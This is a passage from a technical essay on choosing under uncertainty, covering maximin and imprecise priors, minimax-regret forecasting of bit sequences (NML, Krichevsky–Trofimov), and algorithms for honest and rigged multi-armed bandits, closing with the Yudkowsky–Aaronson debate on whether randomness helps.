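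Supporters of the rule can reply that they always meant the set to be bounded. Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent takes expectations under each distribution in Γ, so a remote catastrophe gets only as much weight as the most pessimistic distribution in Γ gives it. Grünwald and Halpern add that a sharp boundary is sometimes natural, as in Ellsberg's urn, where the number of black balls must lie between 0 and 60. This reply answers the charge that the rule is empty, but it leaves open where the boundary should be when there is no known count to fix it.

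Soares also complains that maximin agents stay defensive however favourable their environment is. He is right for some versions of Γ. Suppose balls are drawn repeatedly with replacement, and Γ contains every prior over the possible urns. One of those priors assigns probability 1 to the urn containing exactly one black ball. If half of a thousand draws are black, that prior has predicted very badly, but updating by Bayes' rule leaves the probability at 1, and the prior stays in Γ. The agent therefore still values a black ticket at 0.1. To learn, it has to discard priors that predict badly, or exclude priors like this one from the start.

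In another of his examples, a tennis match is over, and the agent's probability that Anabel won may be anything from 0 to 1. Soares points out that the agent would refuse a bet at a billion to one on a player of its choice, because whichever player it names may have lost. If a coin names the player instead, the agent has an even chance of winning the bet, whoever won the match, and should accept. It must commit to the coin's choice before seeing it, because dilation will make it want to withdraw once it does.

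Some philosophers accept indeterminate beliefs without accepting maximin. They hold that when evidence doesn't support a precise probability, an agent that reports one claims knowledge it lacks. An agent that has to choose a ticket may do so for other reasons, so its choice doesn't show that it had a precise probability. On their usual rule, one act is better than another only if it has a higher expected payoff under every distribution in Γ. Neither red nor black is then better, even if the prize on black rises from 9 to 10, whereas an agent that was merely indifferent would prefer black after the increase.

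This rule avoids the forced reversal. After the announcement that the ball isn't yellow, keeping the black ticket is as permissible as switching, so the agent can follow its plan without acting against its preferences. But the rule alone doesn't forbid paying the dealer's two fees, so the agent still has to remember its earlier choices. The rule also gives very little guidance when Γ is wide. Soares would ask what the agent gains by withholding a best guess, since it has to act anyway. The answer has to be that the best guess is arbitrary. That is plausible for a question about the distant future, but less so for an urn where black and yellow are symmetrical.

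### Letting an attitude to risk choose the prior

In *Taking risks and picking priors* (2020), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew instead applies caution only once, when the agent chooses a prior. The agent can then average as usual. The idea goes back to William James, who held that people may reasonably differ in how much they want to believe truths and how much they want to avoid errors.

Pettigrew treats each possible prior as an option whose payoff is its accuracy, and chooses among them using a generalised version of a rule Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951. Hurwicz's rule scores an option by a weighted average of its best and worst payoffs. The generalised rule ranks all of an option's payoffs from best to worst and gives each rank its own weight, with the weights adding to 1. Putting all the weight on the last rank gives maximin.

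Suppose an agent gives three possible worlds probabilities c₁ ≥ c₂ ≥ c₃. Its accuracy is highest if the first world is the true one and lowest if the third is. The Hurwicz score weights these accuracies by rank, from best to worst, so it equals the accuracy the agent would expect if the weights were the worlds' probabilities. Pettigrew measures accuracy with strictly proper scores, which an agent can expect to maximise only by reporting its real probabilities. The best prior is therefore the weights themselves if they run from largest to smallest, and otherwise the closest set of probabilities in that order.

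| Weights on best, middle and worst accuracy | Prior over the three worlds, in any order |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 (maximin) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |

Many attitudes to risk, not only extreme caution, lead an agent to equal probabilities. Bolder agents favour some worlds over others, but the rule doesn't determine which.

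Pettigrew's rule is for agents with no relevant evidence. In Ellsberg's urn, the last row of the table could give red a probability of 0.5, although the agent knows that the probability is 1/3. The natural repair is to set red at 1/3 and apply the rule only to whether a non-red ball is black or yellow. A cautious agent then gives each colour 1/3. An agent that puts a weight of 0.75 on the better outcome gives either black or yellow 1/2 and the other 1/6. If it favours black, it prefers a bet on black to a bet on red, and a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". If it favours yellow, it has the opposite preferences.

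Because each agent ends up with a single prior, neither makes Ellsberg's pair of choices, shows the reversal, or has a reason to avoid information. So Pettigrew's account can justify a cautious person's belief that the colours are equally likely, but not their preference for the red ticket.

The preference returns if the agent applies the same rule to the tickets. There are 61 possible urns, with 0 to 60 black balls. The red ticket has an expected payoff of 3 in each, while the black ticket's ranges evenly from 0 to 6. Any agent that gives more weight to worse ranks values the black ticket below 3 and prefers red. By the same calculation, it prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". But if it reuses those weights after hearing that the ball isn't yellow, it switches to red, and the dealer can profit from it again.

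A cautious prior can prevent an agent from learning. Suppose the possible worlds are sequences of draws from the urn, with each ball put back before the next draw. The most cautious prior treats every sequence of colours as equally likely, so, as with the die rolls, the balls already drawn tell the agent nothing about the next one. In *An alternative model of permissivism about epistemic risk*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2021) objects that a rational prior has to favour some possibilities over others, for instance by expecting observed patterns to continue.

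Schwarz would start from a range of priors that all meet this standard and choose among them according to the agent's attitude to risk. After seeing 17 green birds, a bold agent might give the next one a probability of 0.9 of being green and a cautious agent 0.8. He represents these attitudes with accuracy scores that are not proper, which means an agent can expect to do better with probabilities other than its own. A score that cubes the error pushes agents towards treating all possibilities alike, and one that uses the plain error pushes them towards ruling out sceptical possibilities. Schwarz considers both extremes irrational and suggests that neither score may be permissible, which leaves open how to find a score that favours a reasonable prior between them.

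## Predicting a sequence of bits that may follow no law

A forecaster may know even less than the bettor, who knew that the urn held a fixed set of balls. Suppose it has to predict 1,000 bits, one at a time, without knowing their source. The source could be a coin, a machine or an opponent who reads every forecast before choosing the next bit. Each time, the forecaster announces a probability that the next bit will be 1, sees the bit and is scored by log loss.

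If we multiply the probabilities the forecaster gave to the bits that occurred, we get a probability q(x) for the whole sequence x. A forecasting strategy is therefore the same as a probability distribution over sequences, and its total loss on x is −log₂ q(x).

The probabilities that a strategy assigns to the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences add up to 1, so at least one sequence has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ or less, and the strategy loses at least 1,000 bits on it. The only strategy that never loses more than 1,000 bits is to announce one half every time. This is also the safest forecast by the argument used for the loaded die, with a Γ that contains every distribution over sequences. A forecaster that uses this strategy loses exactly 1,000 bits on every sequence and learns nothing from the bits it sees, so it still announces one half after 900 ones in a row.

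### Competing with the best coin

Switching from loss to regret doesn't help by itself. In hindsight, the best forecaster predicts every bit correctly with certainty and loses nothing, so regret equals loss and the answer is again one half. For regret to help, the forecaster has to be compared with a smaller class of forecasters.

Let the class consist of fixed coins, each of which gives 1 the same probability θ every time. If a sequence of n bits contains k ones, the best coin in hindsight has θ = k/n and gives the sequence the probability

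b(x) = (k/n)ᵏ × ((n − k)/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

With 900 ones in 1,000 bits, this coin loses 469 bits.

The forecaster would like to set q(x) = b(x) for every x, but these numbers add up to more than 1. For two bits, b is 1 for 00 and 11 and 1/4 for 01 and 10, so the total is 2.5. Shtarkov's solution, published in 1987, is to divide by the total, S, so that q(x) = b(x)/S. Statisticians call this the normalised maximum-likelihood (NML) forecast. In the two-bit example, it gives 00 and 11 a probability of 0.4 each, and 01 and 10 a probability of 0.1 each. The forecaster therefore gives a probability of one half to the first bit being 1, and 0.8 to the second bit being the same as the first.

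NML's regret is log₂ b(x) − log₂ q(x), which equals log₂ S on every sequence. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* shows that no strategy has a smaller worst-case regret. Each strategy's probabilities add up to 1, so any other strategy must give some sequence a lower probability than NML does, and its regret on that sequence is more than log₂ S. Since NML's regret is the same on every sequence, an opponent gains nothing by reading its forecasts in advance, whereas the merchant's die had to stay hidden.

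To find S for coins, group the sequences by their number of ones. The sequences with k ones contribute the chance that a coin with θ = k/n shows exactly k ones, which is about 1/√(2πnθ(1 − θ)) unless θ is very close to 0 or 1. Replacing the sum over k by an integral over θ gives

S ≈ √(n/2π) × ∫ dθ/√(θ(1 − θ)) = √(n/2π) × π = √(nπ/2).

The regret is therefore about half of log₂(nπ/2). For 1,000 bits, S is about 40 and the regret is 5.3 bits. The tutorial interprets S as the number of distinguishable members of the class, so about 40 coins can be told apart with 1,000 tosses, and the regret is the number of bits needed to specify one of them.

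| Total loss (bits) | 1,000 ones | 900 ones | 500 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best coin in hindsight | 0 | 469.0 | 1,000 |
| One half every time | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| NML | 5.3 | 474.3 | 1,005.3 |
| Krichevsky–Trofimov rule | 5.8 | 474.3 | 1,005.3 |
| Laplace's rule | 10.0 | 474.4 | 1,004.7 |

NML can lose 5.3 bits more than a forecaster who always announces one half, but it can also lose up to 995 bits fewer. This holds even if no coin produced the bits. NML needs every bit to calculate what each coin would have lost, so the problem is harder for an agent that sees only the payoff of the option it chose.

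NML also requires the length of the sequence in advance. After an opening 1, the probability it assigns to the next bit being 1 is 0.8 if the sequence has two bits and 0.795 if it has three. For larger classes, computing S can be impractical. Liu, Attias and Roy (2024) note in *Sequential Probability Assignment with Contexts* that forecasters often use NML as a benchmark for simpler methods instead of using it directly.

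### The least favourable prior

The simpler methods are averages over the class. To see why they do so well, suppose that nature chooses a coin with unknown θ instead of a sequence, and that the coin produces the bits. The forecaster's expected regret is its expected loss minus the expected loss of forecasting with the true θ. Coding theorists call this the redundancy.

According to the redundancy-capacity theorem, the smallest worst-case redundancy a forecaster can achieve equals the smallest average redundancy it can achieve when Nature draws the coin from the least favourable prior. Bondaschi and Gastpar (2025) give a short proof in *The Conditional Regret-Capacity Theorem for Batch Universal Prediction*. For any prior w over coins, let the mixture be the average of the coins' distributions over sequences, weighted by w. The average redundancy of a strategy q is then the mutual information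 I(w), which is the average number of bits the sequence gives about the coin, plus a penalty that is zero if q is the mixture and positive otherwise. So I(w) is a lower bound on every strategy's average redundancy, and therefore on its worst-case redundancy.

Now take the prior that makes I(w) as large as possible, and call that largest value C. If the mixture's redundancy were above C for some coin, moving a little prior probability onto that coin would raise the mutual information above its maximum, which is impossible. The mixture's worst-case redundancy is therefore at most C, and by the first half of the proof no strategy can do better. (C is also the capacity of a noisy channel whose input is the coin and whose output is the bits, hence the theorem's name.)

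Grünwald and Dawid obtain this theorem by replacing the loss in their game with regret, the excess over what an informed forecaster would lose. Nature maximises loss by picking the fair coin, about which there is nothing useful to learn. To maximise regret, it instead spreads its choice over the coins so that there is as much as possible to learn. For a single bit, the least favourable prior puts probability one half on a coin that always lands 0 and one half on a coin that always lands 1.

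For 1,000 bits, C is about 4.6 bits. This is lower than NML's 5.3 because the best coin in hindsight fits the sequence about 0.7 bits better on average than the true coin does.

Bondaschi and Gastpar's own version of the theorem adds training data, to imitate how developers train language models. If the forecaster has already seen ten long sequences from the same coin, its expected regret on another sequence of the same length falls to about 0.07 bits.

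### Why a simple average is nearly as safe

Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron showed in 1994 that the least favourable prior approaches Jeffreys's prior as the sequence gets longer. For coins, Jeffreys's prior has a density proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which is highest when θ is near 0 or 1.

The same prior also works well on individual sequences. Only coins close to k/n give a sequence a probability comparable to b(x), and the width of their range is proportional to √(θ(1 − θ)/n). The mixture's probability for the sequence is roughly b(x) times the prior density near k/n times this width. If the density is proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), the product of density and width is the same for every sequence that isn't nearly all zeros or all ones. Like NML, the mixture then has nearly equal regret on all these sequences.

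Forecasting with this mixture requires no integration. After t bits, of which k were ones, the forecaster gives a probability of (k + ½)/(t + 1) that the next bit is 1. Grünwald and Roos (2019) point out in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* that this formula, the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule, reproduces the Jeffreys mixture exactly. Using it doesn't require knowing the length of the sequence, and in the table it is never more than half a bit worse than NML. Laplace's older rule, (k + 1)/(t + 2), comes from a uniform prior and is almost five bits worse than NML when every bit is 1.

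NML for coins can itself be a mixture. For two bits, it is the mixture under a prior that gives probability 0.3 to the coin that always lands 0, 0.4 to the fair coin and 0.3 to the coin that always lands 1. *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation* (2014) gives such priors for sequences of up to 500 bits. These priors change with the length of the sequence, as the rod workshop's least favourable prior changed with the gauge, so they are poor statements of belief.

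In this problem, an averaging forecaster with a spread-out prior nearly achieves the worst-case guarantee, even though it isn't designed to. If it gives equal weight to M rivals, it never loses more than log₂ M bits beyond the best of them, because it assigns every sequence at least 1/M of the probability that the best rival does. But the prior has to cover coins that predict the sequence well. A forecaster whose uniform prior covers only coins between 0.4 and 0.6 loses about 803 bits on the sequence with 900 ones.

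The choice of penalty also matters less than it did for the loaded die, where each penalty had its own safe forecast. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) constructs a single online forecaster whose regret is on the order of the logarithm of the class size under both log loss and squared error. Its regret under zero-one loss is also limited, but grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds.

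### Rivals that are too weak or too strong

Low regret means little when every forecaster in the comparison class predicts poorly. On the sequence 0101…, every fixed coin loses at least 1,000 bits, so a forecaster with a regret of 5.3 bits nearly matches the best coin but does no better than guessing.

The remedy is to compare the forecaster with better rivals, each using two coins, one after a 0 and the other after a 1. A forecaster that applies the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule separately after 0s and after 1s loses only about 12 bits on the alternating sequence. If the previous bit doesn't matter, the second coin adds a few bits to the loss.

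Grünwald and Roos state that, for well-behaved classes, each parameter adds about half of log₂ n to the regret, or about 5 bits for 1,000 outcomes. Forecasters that use the last j bits need 2ʲ parameters, one for each pattern of those bits, so the regret grows quickly with j. In the extreme case, the class contains a perfect predictor for every sequence. Then b(x) is always 1, S is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and NML assigns probability one half to every bit. Minimising worst-case loss is therefore the same as minimising worst-case regret against a class that contains every possible forecaster.

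For some simple classes, the minimax regret is infinite. Suppose someone must forecast one reading of the workshop's gauge, and readings are normally distributed with variance 1 around an unknown mean. Wherever the reading falls, the best rival in hindsight is centred on it and has a density of 0.4 there. The integral of 0.4 over the whole line is infinite, so Shtarkov's division is impossible. If the mean must lie between −m and m, the integral is 1 + 0.8m, and the regret is 3.2 bits for m = 10 and 9.6 bits for m = 1,000.

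Grünwald and Roos report that the same thing happens for almost every standard model with unbounded outcomes. They find limiting the parameters unsatisfactory because it is unclear where the limits should go. They prefer to give each member of the class a weight and allow the forecaster more regret where the weight is small. This works, but choosing the weights again requires an opinion about which possibilities deserve more protection.

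### Large classes and half-hostile data

The number of parameters is not always a good measure of how hard a class is to compete with. Aggarwal (2026), in *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction*, studies bits whose log-odds are a weighted sum of all past inputs, where each input is a random +1 or −1. The weights are unknown, and there is no limit to how many may matter. But the weight on the input from j steps ago has a known maximum size rⱼ, and these maximums have a finite sum. Over T rounds, the minimax expected regret is at most

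½ Σ log₂(1 + (T − j + 1)rⱼ²), summed over j from 1 to T,

and it is at least a fixed fraction of this, where the fraction depends only on the sum of the maximums.

A weight with a small maximum adds little extra loss, because even ignoring it would make the predictions only slightly worse. If the maximums are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the formula gives less than 11 bits of extra loss for 1,000 rounds, about as much as two ordinary parameters add. Aggarwal proves the lower bound with the mutual-information argument from the redundancy-capacity theorem. A Bayesian mixture with a normal prior on each weight achieves the upper bound, even though the prior gives some probability to weights outside the allowed range.

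Other classes need a more general measure of size. In *On the Minimax Regret of Sequential Probability Assignment via Square-Root Entropy*, Jia, Polyanskiy and Rakhlin (2025) count how many representative forecasters are needed for every member of the class to be close to one of them, measuring closeness on the square roots of the probabilities. If the logarithm of this count grows like (1/α)ᵖ as the permitted distance α shrinks, the regret over n rounds is at most of order n^(p/(p+2)) for p up to 2, apart from logarithmic factors. That is the cube root of n for p = 1 and the square root for p = 2. For larger p the bound is n^((p−1)/p), so the regret per bit still falls towards zero, but slowly.

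The measure fails for some classes, such as renewal processes, where the gaps between successive 1s are independent draws from an unknown distribution. The true minimax regret is of order √n, but Jia and colleagues show that their entropy for this class is at least of order n, which makes the bound useless.

Side information can make even a one-parameter class impossible to compete with. Suppose the forecaster sees a number between 0 and 1 before each bit, and each rival predicts 1 exactly when the number is above its own threshold. An adversary first shows ½, then sends whichever bit the forecaster thought less likely. It repeats this for each later bit, showing the midpoint of the interval where the threshold could still be. The forecaster loses at least 1 bit every time, while some threshold predicts all 1,000 bits perfectly.

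This attack requires the adversary to choose each number exactly. A "smoothed" adversary can only choose a distribution for each number, whose density may nowhere exceed 1/σ times that of some base distribution. With σ = 1, the numbers are independent draws from the base distribution, and as σ approaches 0, the adversary regains full control.

For many simple classes, a forecaster that knows the base distribution can keep its regret to roughly the number of parameters, times logarithmic factors. Liu and Roy (2026), in *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure*, study a forecaster that doesn't know the base distribution. They assume that some member of the class generates the bits. For classes with d parameters, their method has regret of order √(dT/σ) over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors. They also construct classes for which no method can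 do substantially better. The regret is higher than with a known base distribution because the numbers the forecaster has already seen may not be representative of those to come. Their method is again a Bayesian mixture, over a finite set of representative rivals that it rebuilds from time to time. It adds a little probability to every outcome, so that no single bit can cause an enormous loss.

*Learning with Simulators* (2026) also limits the adversary, by assuming that the side information comes from some source in a known family. Learning is possible if one code can compress data from every source in the family almost as well as a code designed for that source, that is, if the family's minimax redundancy is small. The condition can't be dropped altogether, because for any number D there is a family with redundancy at most D, and a very simple class of rivals, for which every method has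 regret of order D, or of order T if the number of rounds T is less than D.

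## Choosing among options whose payoffs may be rigged

The forecaster of bits saw every outcome, so it could work out what each rival would have lost. An agent that plays slot machines sees only the payoff of the machine it chose. To learn whether another machine is better, it has to play that machine, which costs money if the machine is worse. Computer scientists call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machine's old nickname, the one-armed bandit.

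Suppose an agent plays one of two slot machines in each of 10,000 rounds, and each play pays between 0 and 1. The agent's regret is what the better machine would have paid over all the rounds, minus what the agent received. In an honest casino, each machine has fixed odds that the agent doesn't know. In a rigged casino, an adversary sets every payoff and may know how the agent chooses. Peter Auer and colleagues published a standard algorithm for each case in 2002.

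### Fixed odds

The algorithm for honest machines is UCB1, short for "upper confidence bound". In the version given by the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), the agent plays each machine once. Before each later round t, it computes an index for each machine,

average payoff so far + √(3 ln t / 2N),

where N is the number of times it has played that machine, and plays the machine with the higher index. The second term makes the index very likely to exceed the machine's true average. A machine therefore gets a turn either because it has paid well or because the agent knows little about it, and in the second case playing it shrinks the bonus.

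If one machine pays 1 on 60 percent of plays and the other on 40 percent, the gap Δ is 0.2. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) prove a regret bound in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* that comes to (6 ln n)/Δ + 3 for two machines and n rounds, or 279 for 10,000 rounds. Typical regret is much lower, about 49, because after about 245 plays of the worse machine, its bonus is too small to make up for its lower average. In the long run, no agent that learns well on all honest machines can have regret that grows more slowly than about 2.5 ln n on this pair, which is 23 at 10,000 rounds.

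Regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds when the gap between the machines stays fixed. If the machines paid 50.5 and 49.5 percent, 10,000 rounds would barely be enough to tell them apart, and an agent that settled on the wrong one would lose 100 relative to the better machine, which is the square root of the number of rounds. So regret over n rounds can be of order √n even in an honest casino, if the gap is the least favourable one for that number of rounds.

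### Rigging the machines

UCB1 uses no randomness, so anyone who knows the algorithm can simulate it. In every round, the adversary makes the machine that UCB1 is about to play pay 0 and the other machine pay 1. The agent receives nothing. The two machines' payoffs total 10,000, so always playing the better one would have earned at least 5,000, which is the agent's regret. The adversary doesn't have to watch the game, because it can write down the whole list of payoffs before the first round. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out that the same trick works against every deterministic agent.

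Exp3, the algorithm for rigged machines, chooses at random. It works with losses, which are 1 minus the payoffs, and each round has three steps:

1. The agent draws a machine using its current probabilities, which start out equal.
2. It divides the loss it observes by the probability with which it chose that machine, and adds the result to the machine's running total. The other total doesn't change.
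3. It makes each machine's new probability proportional to exp(−η × running total), where η is a small number that sets the speed of learning.

The division corrects for how rarely the agent plays a machine. If the agent plays a machine a quarter of the time and the machine's loss is 1, the agent records a loss of 4 when it plays the machine and 0 when it doesn't, which averages to the true loss of 1. The totals are therefore right on average, whatever the adversary does.

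With K machines, the regret is at most nKη/2 + (ln K)/η. The first term is regret from noisy estimates, and the second is regret from learning slowly. For two machines and 10,000 rounds, the bound is smallest when η is 0.0083, which makes each term about 83 and the total about 167.

The agent incurs the second term even when the machines are honest. On the 60 and 40 percent machines, Exp3's log-odds of choosing the better machine grow by only ηΔ a round on average, so after 1,000 rounds it still plays the worse one about 16 percent of the time. Without noise, the total regret would be (ln 2)/η, or 83, and noise raises it to roughly 100. Widening the gap to 90 and 10 percent would hardly help Exp3, whose regret would stay above 80, while UCB1's would fall to about 16.

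### One algorithm for both casinos

Bubeck and Slivkins (2012), in *The best of both worlds*, asked whether one algorithm could do nearly as well as UCB1 in an honest casino and as Exp3 in a rigged one. Their algorithm, SAO, assumes at first that the machines are honest. It plays both equally often until one looks clearly better, then mostly plays that one and tries the other with a probability that shrinks over time. After each round it checks whether the apparent gap between the machines has stayed about the same size, and whether two estimates of each machine's average payoff still agree. If either check fails, it switches to a version of Exp3 for the rest of the game.

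The checks must be strict enough that an adversary who passes them can't do much harm, but loose enough that honest machines nearly always pass, even though the agent seldom plays one of them. Bubeck and Slivkins were surprised that both were possible. Ignoring further logarithmic factors, SAO's regret is of order (log n)² on honest machines with a fixed gap and √n on rigged ones. They called it a proof of concept, and the size of its constants supports that description. The simplified version for two machines leaves its first phase when the estimated averages after t rounds differ by 24C/√t, where C is of order log n. If C is ln n, the required difference after 10,000 rounds is 2.2, which is larger than the estimates can differ by.

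Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, found a much simpler method that has no tests and no switch. It records losses as Exp3 does, but sets the probability of machine i to

wᵢ = 4 / (η(Lᵢ − x))².

Here Lᵢ is the machine's running total, η is 2/√t in round t, and x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A computer can find x in a few steps. As a machine falls behind, its probability shrinks with the square of the distance instead of exponentially.

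On honest machines, the worse machine's total falls behind by about Δt after t rounds, so the formula gives it a probability of roughly 1/(Δ²t). Over n rounds, the agent therefore plays it about (ln n)/Δ² times, each adding Δ to the regret, for a total of about (ln n)/Δ. This is the right amount of exploration, because with much less the agent would too often settle on the wrong machine. With other rules in the same family, including Exp3's, the agent would need to know the gap Δ in advance to explore at this rate.

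The proof uses one inequality for both casinos. Let w be the worse machine's probability in round t. Leaving out smaller terms, the regret R is at most the sum over rounds of c√(w/t), for some constant c. Since w can't exceed 1, this sum is at most of order √n whatever the payoffs are. On honest machines, R is also exactly the sum of Δw. Writing R as 2R − R then gives

R ≤ sum of (2c√(w/t) − Δw) ≤ sum of c²/(Δt),

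because no value of w makes the bracket larger than c²/(Δt). The last sum grows like (ln n)/Δ.

| Regret with two machines | 60% and 40%, 10,000 rounds | 60% and 40%, 1,000,000 rounds | Any payoffs, 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | about 49 | about 99 | can reach 5,000 |
| Exp3 | about 100 | about 1,000 | at most 167 |
| Tsallis-INF | at most 295 | at most 406 | at most 567 |

The entries for Tsallis-INF are guarantees, and its actual regret is much lower. In Zimmert and Seldin's simulations of honest machines, which ran for up to 10 million rounds, it had lower regret than both UCB1 and Exp3. A refined version came close to Thompson Sampling, the best method in that test. In the long run, this version's guarantee is within a factor of two of the lowest possible regret when the odds are close to even and the gap is small. The proof requires a single best machine, but regret didn't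 rise in simulations with several equally good ones.

Thompson Sampling is an averaging agent. It keeps a posterior for each machine's odds, draws one value from each posterior and plays the machine with the highest draw. Its prior treats the odds as fixed, and Zimmert and Seldin's second experiment broke that assumption. One machine was always better by Δ, but both machines alternated between high-paying and low-paying phases, each phase 1.6 times as long as the last. The regret of both Thompson Sampling and UCB1 grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds. Their averages mix the phases, so a machine can look good just because the agent played it mostly in high-paying phases. The shifts hardly affected Exp3 or Tsallis-INF.

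### Partial tampering and impossible combinations

Between the two casinos lies one where the machines are honest but someone tampers with some of the payoffs. For each round, take the largest change to either machine's payoff, and let C be the total of these changes. Zimmert and Seldin show that the regret of Tsallis-INF is then of order

(ln n)/Δ + √(C(ln n)/Δ).

With a gap of 0.2 and 100 completely falsified rounds out of 10,000, the two terms are 46 and 68, before constant factors. An earlier guarantee had KC, which is 200 here, in place of the square root. The agent doesn't need to know C, or whether anyone is tampering. But if the tampering affects a fixed share of the rounds, C grows with n and the bound is no better than order √n, with a logarithmic factor.

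All the guarantees for Exp3 and Tsallis-INF limit "pseudo-regret", which compares the agent with the machine that is best on average over many runs. Expected regret is stricter because it compares the agent in each run with the machine that turned out best in that run. The two measures are equal if the adversary fixes the payoffs in advance, but they can differ if it reacts to the agent's choices. Exp3.P, a more cautious version of Exp3, limits expected regret even against a reacting adversary, but its guarantee for two machines and 10,000 rounds is 776, compared with 167 for Exp3.

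*An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (Auer and Chiang, 2016) proves that an agent can't combine this stricter protection with the best performance on machines that aren't rigged. Suppose machine 1 always pays 1/2 and machine 2 pays 1 on 3/8 of plays. An agent whose regret here is of order log n can play machine 2 only rarely. If the game is divided into phases, each three times as long as the last, there must be at least one phase in which the agent plays machine 2 only a handful of times.

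The adversary raises machine 2's odds to 5/8 at the start of that phase. With small but not negligible probability, the agent's few plays of machine 2 look just as they would have at the old odds. The agent then stays with machine 1 and loses an amount almost proportional to n. If the agent instead starts playing machine 2 more often, the adversary lowers its odds again, so the agent never earns the extra money that would have offset the rare large loss. To keep expected regret near √n against such an adversary, the agent must accept regret of order (log n)² on unrigged machines, which is roughly what SAO achieves.

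Sometimes only the agent's final choice counts, for instance if it experiments for 10,000 rounds and then has to name the better machine. Zimmert and Seldin cite a 2018 proof by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues that no method is optimal for both honest and rigged payoffs in this problem.

Recent work mostly extends the double guarantee to richer problems. *Near-Optimal Regret for Distributed Adversarial Bandits* (2026) obtains it for networks of agents that see different losses and communicate only with their neighbours, but leaves open the best possible rate on honest machines. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026) studies options whose payoffs depend linearly on known features, and covers tampering. *Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret Simultaneously in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) adds a guarantee that improves when the best machine loses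 little. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) adds protection relative to a baseline for agents that choose several options at once, but its guarantee for honest payoffs doesn't cover tampering. It also notes that Auer and Chiang's separation of the two kinds of regret doesn't apply directly to its guarantee, because the adversary, the standard of comparison and the rates would first have to match.

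### Does randomness help only against a mind reader?

In November 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Worse Than Random* that randomness does not in itself make an algorithm better. His example is a lock with 160,000 combinations and a program that tries 0-0-0-0 forever. Guessing randomly would be an improvement, but only because the program keeps repeating a combination that has already failed. An agent that makes full use of each failure would do better still by trying every combination once, in order. Yudkowsky's general principle is that if randomness improves an algorithm, some part of it was doing worse than random, and anyone who can see this can usually design a better algorithm without randomness. He allowed exceptions for intelligent opponents and for cases where using all the available knowledge would take too much computation.

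The next day he applied the principle to an apparent counterexample in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*. An agent hears yes-or-no predictions from several experts, follows the weighted majority, and halves the weight of every expert who was wrong. With ten experts, the best of whom makes 100 mistakes, the agent makes at most 249 mistakes. If it instead says "yes" with probability equal to the share of weight on "yes", the bound on its expected mistakes falls to 144.

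Yudkowsky replied that the bounds assume an environment that can foresee everything about the agent except its random bits. If the environment also knows those bits, the better bound no longer holds. He predicted that the deterministic version would do better on real problems, where the environment lacks such foresight. A commenter who simulated independent experts found that the deterministic version did do better, and that both versions made far fewer mistakes than their bounds allowed.

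The computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed that randomness, like the merchant's die, can't improve the average result when the distribution of inputs is known. But he argued that it can still help when the distribution is unknown. Suppose exactly 250 of 1,000 bits are ones, and they are all in the left half or all in the right half. An agent that reads the bits in any fixed order may have to read 251 of them to find out which half has the ones. An agent that reads bits at random finds a one after four on average, whatever the input.

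Aaronson averages only over the agent's own random choices and still takes the worst case over inputs, though some commenters accused him of comparing a worst case with an average. Yudkowsky suggested replacing "in the worst case" with a phrase about an adversarial superintelligence that can read everything in the agent's mind except its random bits. Aaronson accepted the description but said he didn't believe the universe was adversarial. He didn't presume to know which inputs it would supply, and randomness meant he didn't have to guess.

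By the end, the two disagreed mainly about how often an agent knows enough to do without randomness. Yudkowsky expected that any environment too structured to treat as random would have structure worth exploiting. Aaronson answered that programmers usually have only a vague idea of their typical input. Commenters gave the example of quicksort, a sorting method that is very slow if it always splits a list at its first item and the list is already in order. Sorted lists are common, though nobody designs them to slow the program down. *The Power of Noise*, a reply from 2014, added the engineering argument that worst-case guarantees let programmers build software from separate modules.

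The bandit results support Yudkowsky on two points. An adversary who could see Exp3's draws in advance could make the chosen machine pay nothing every time, and Exp3's regret would then be at least 5,000, like UCB1's. UCB1, which is deterministic, also does better than Exp3 when the machines aren't rigged. Thompson Sampling, which randomises, did better than UCB1 in the simulations, but this doesn't refute him, because some deterministic rule would do at least as well for any known distribution of machines. Finding that rule may take far more computation, which is one of his exceptions.

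The machines with generous and stingy phases are harder for him to explain. They followed a timetable and did not react to the agent, yet UCB1 failed on them while Exp3 and Tsallis-INF did well. Being unpredictable was not enough, because Thompson Sampling also chooses randomly and it failed too. Exp3 and Tsallis-INF succeeded because they divide each loss by the probability of having observed it, which keeps the comparison between the machines fair when both change together. A deterministic agent can't do this for the machine it doesn't play. In the expert problem, by contrast, the agent sees the same data whatever it predicts, so randomness can help only by hiding its choice.

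Yudkowsky could still say that an agent aware of the phases should play the machines in adjacent rounds and compare the results, instead of randomising. That is true, but it requires someone to have thought of the phases. Randomising in a bandit problem protects an agent even against patterns its designers didn't foresee, whether or not anyone put them there.

### Mistakes that end the game

On slot machines, an agent using Tsallis-INF gives up little for this protection if the casino is honest, because each mistake lowers its payoff by at most 1 and it can play the other machine in the next round. These small mistakes also let it learn whether the casino is rigged.

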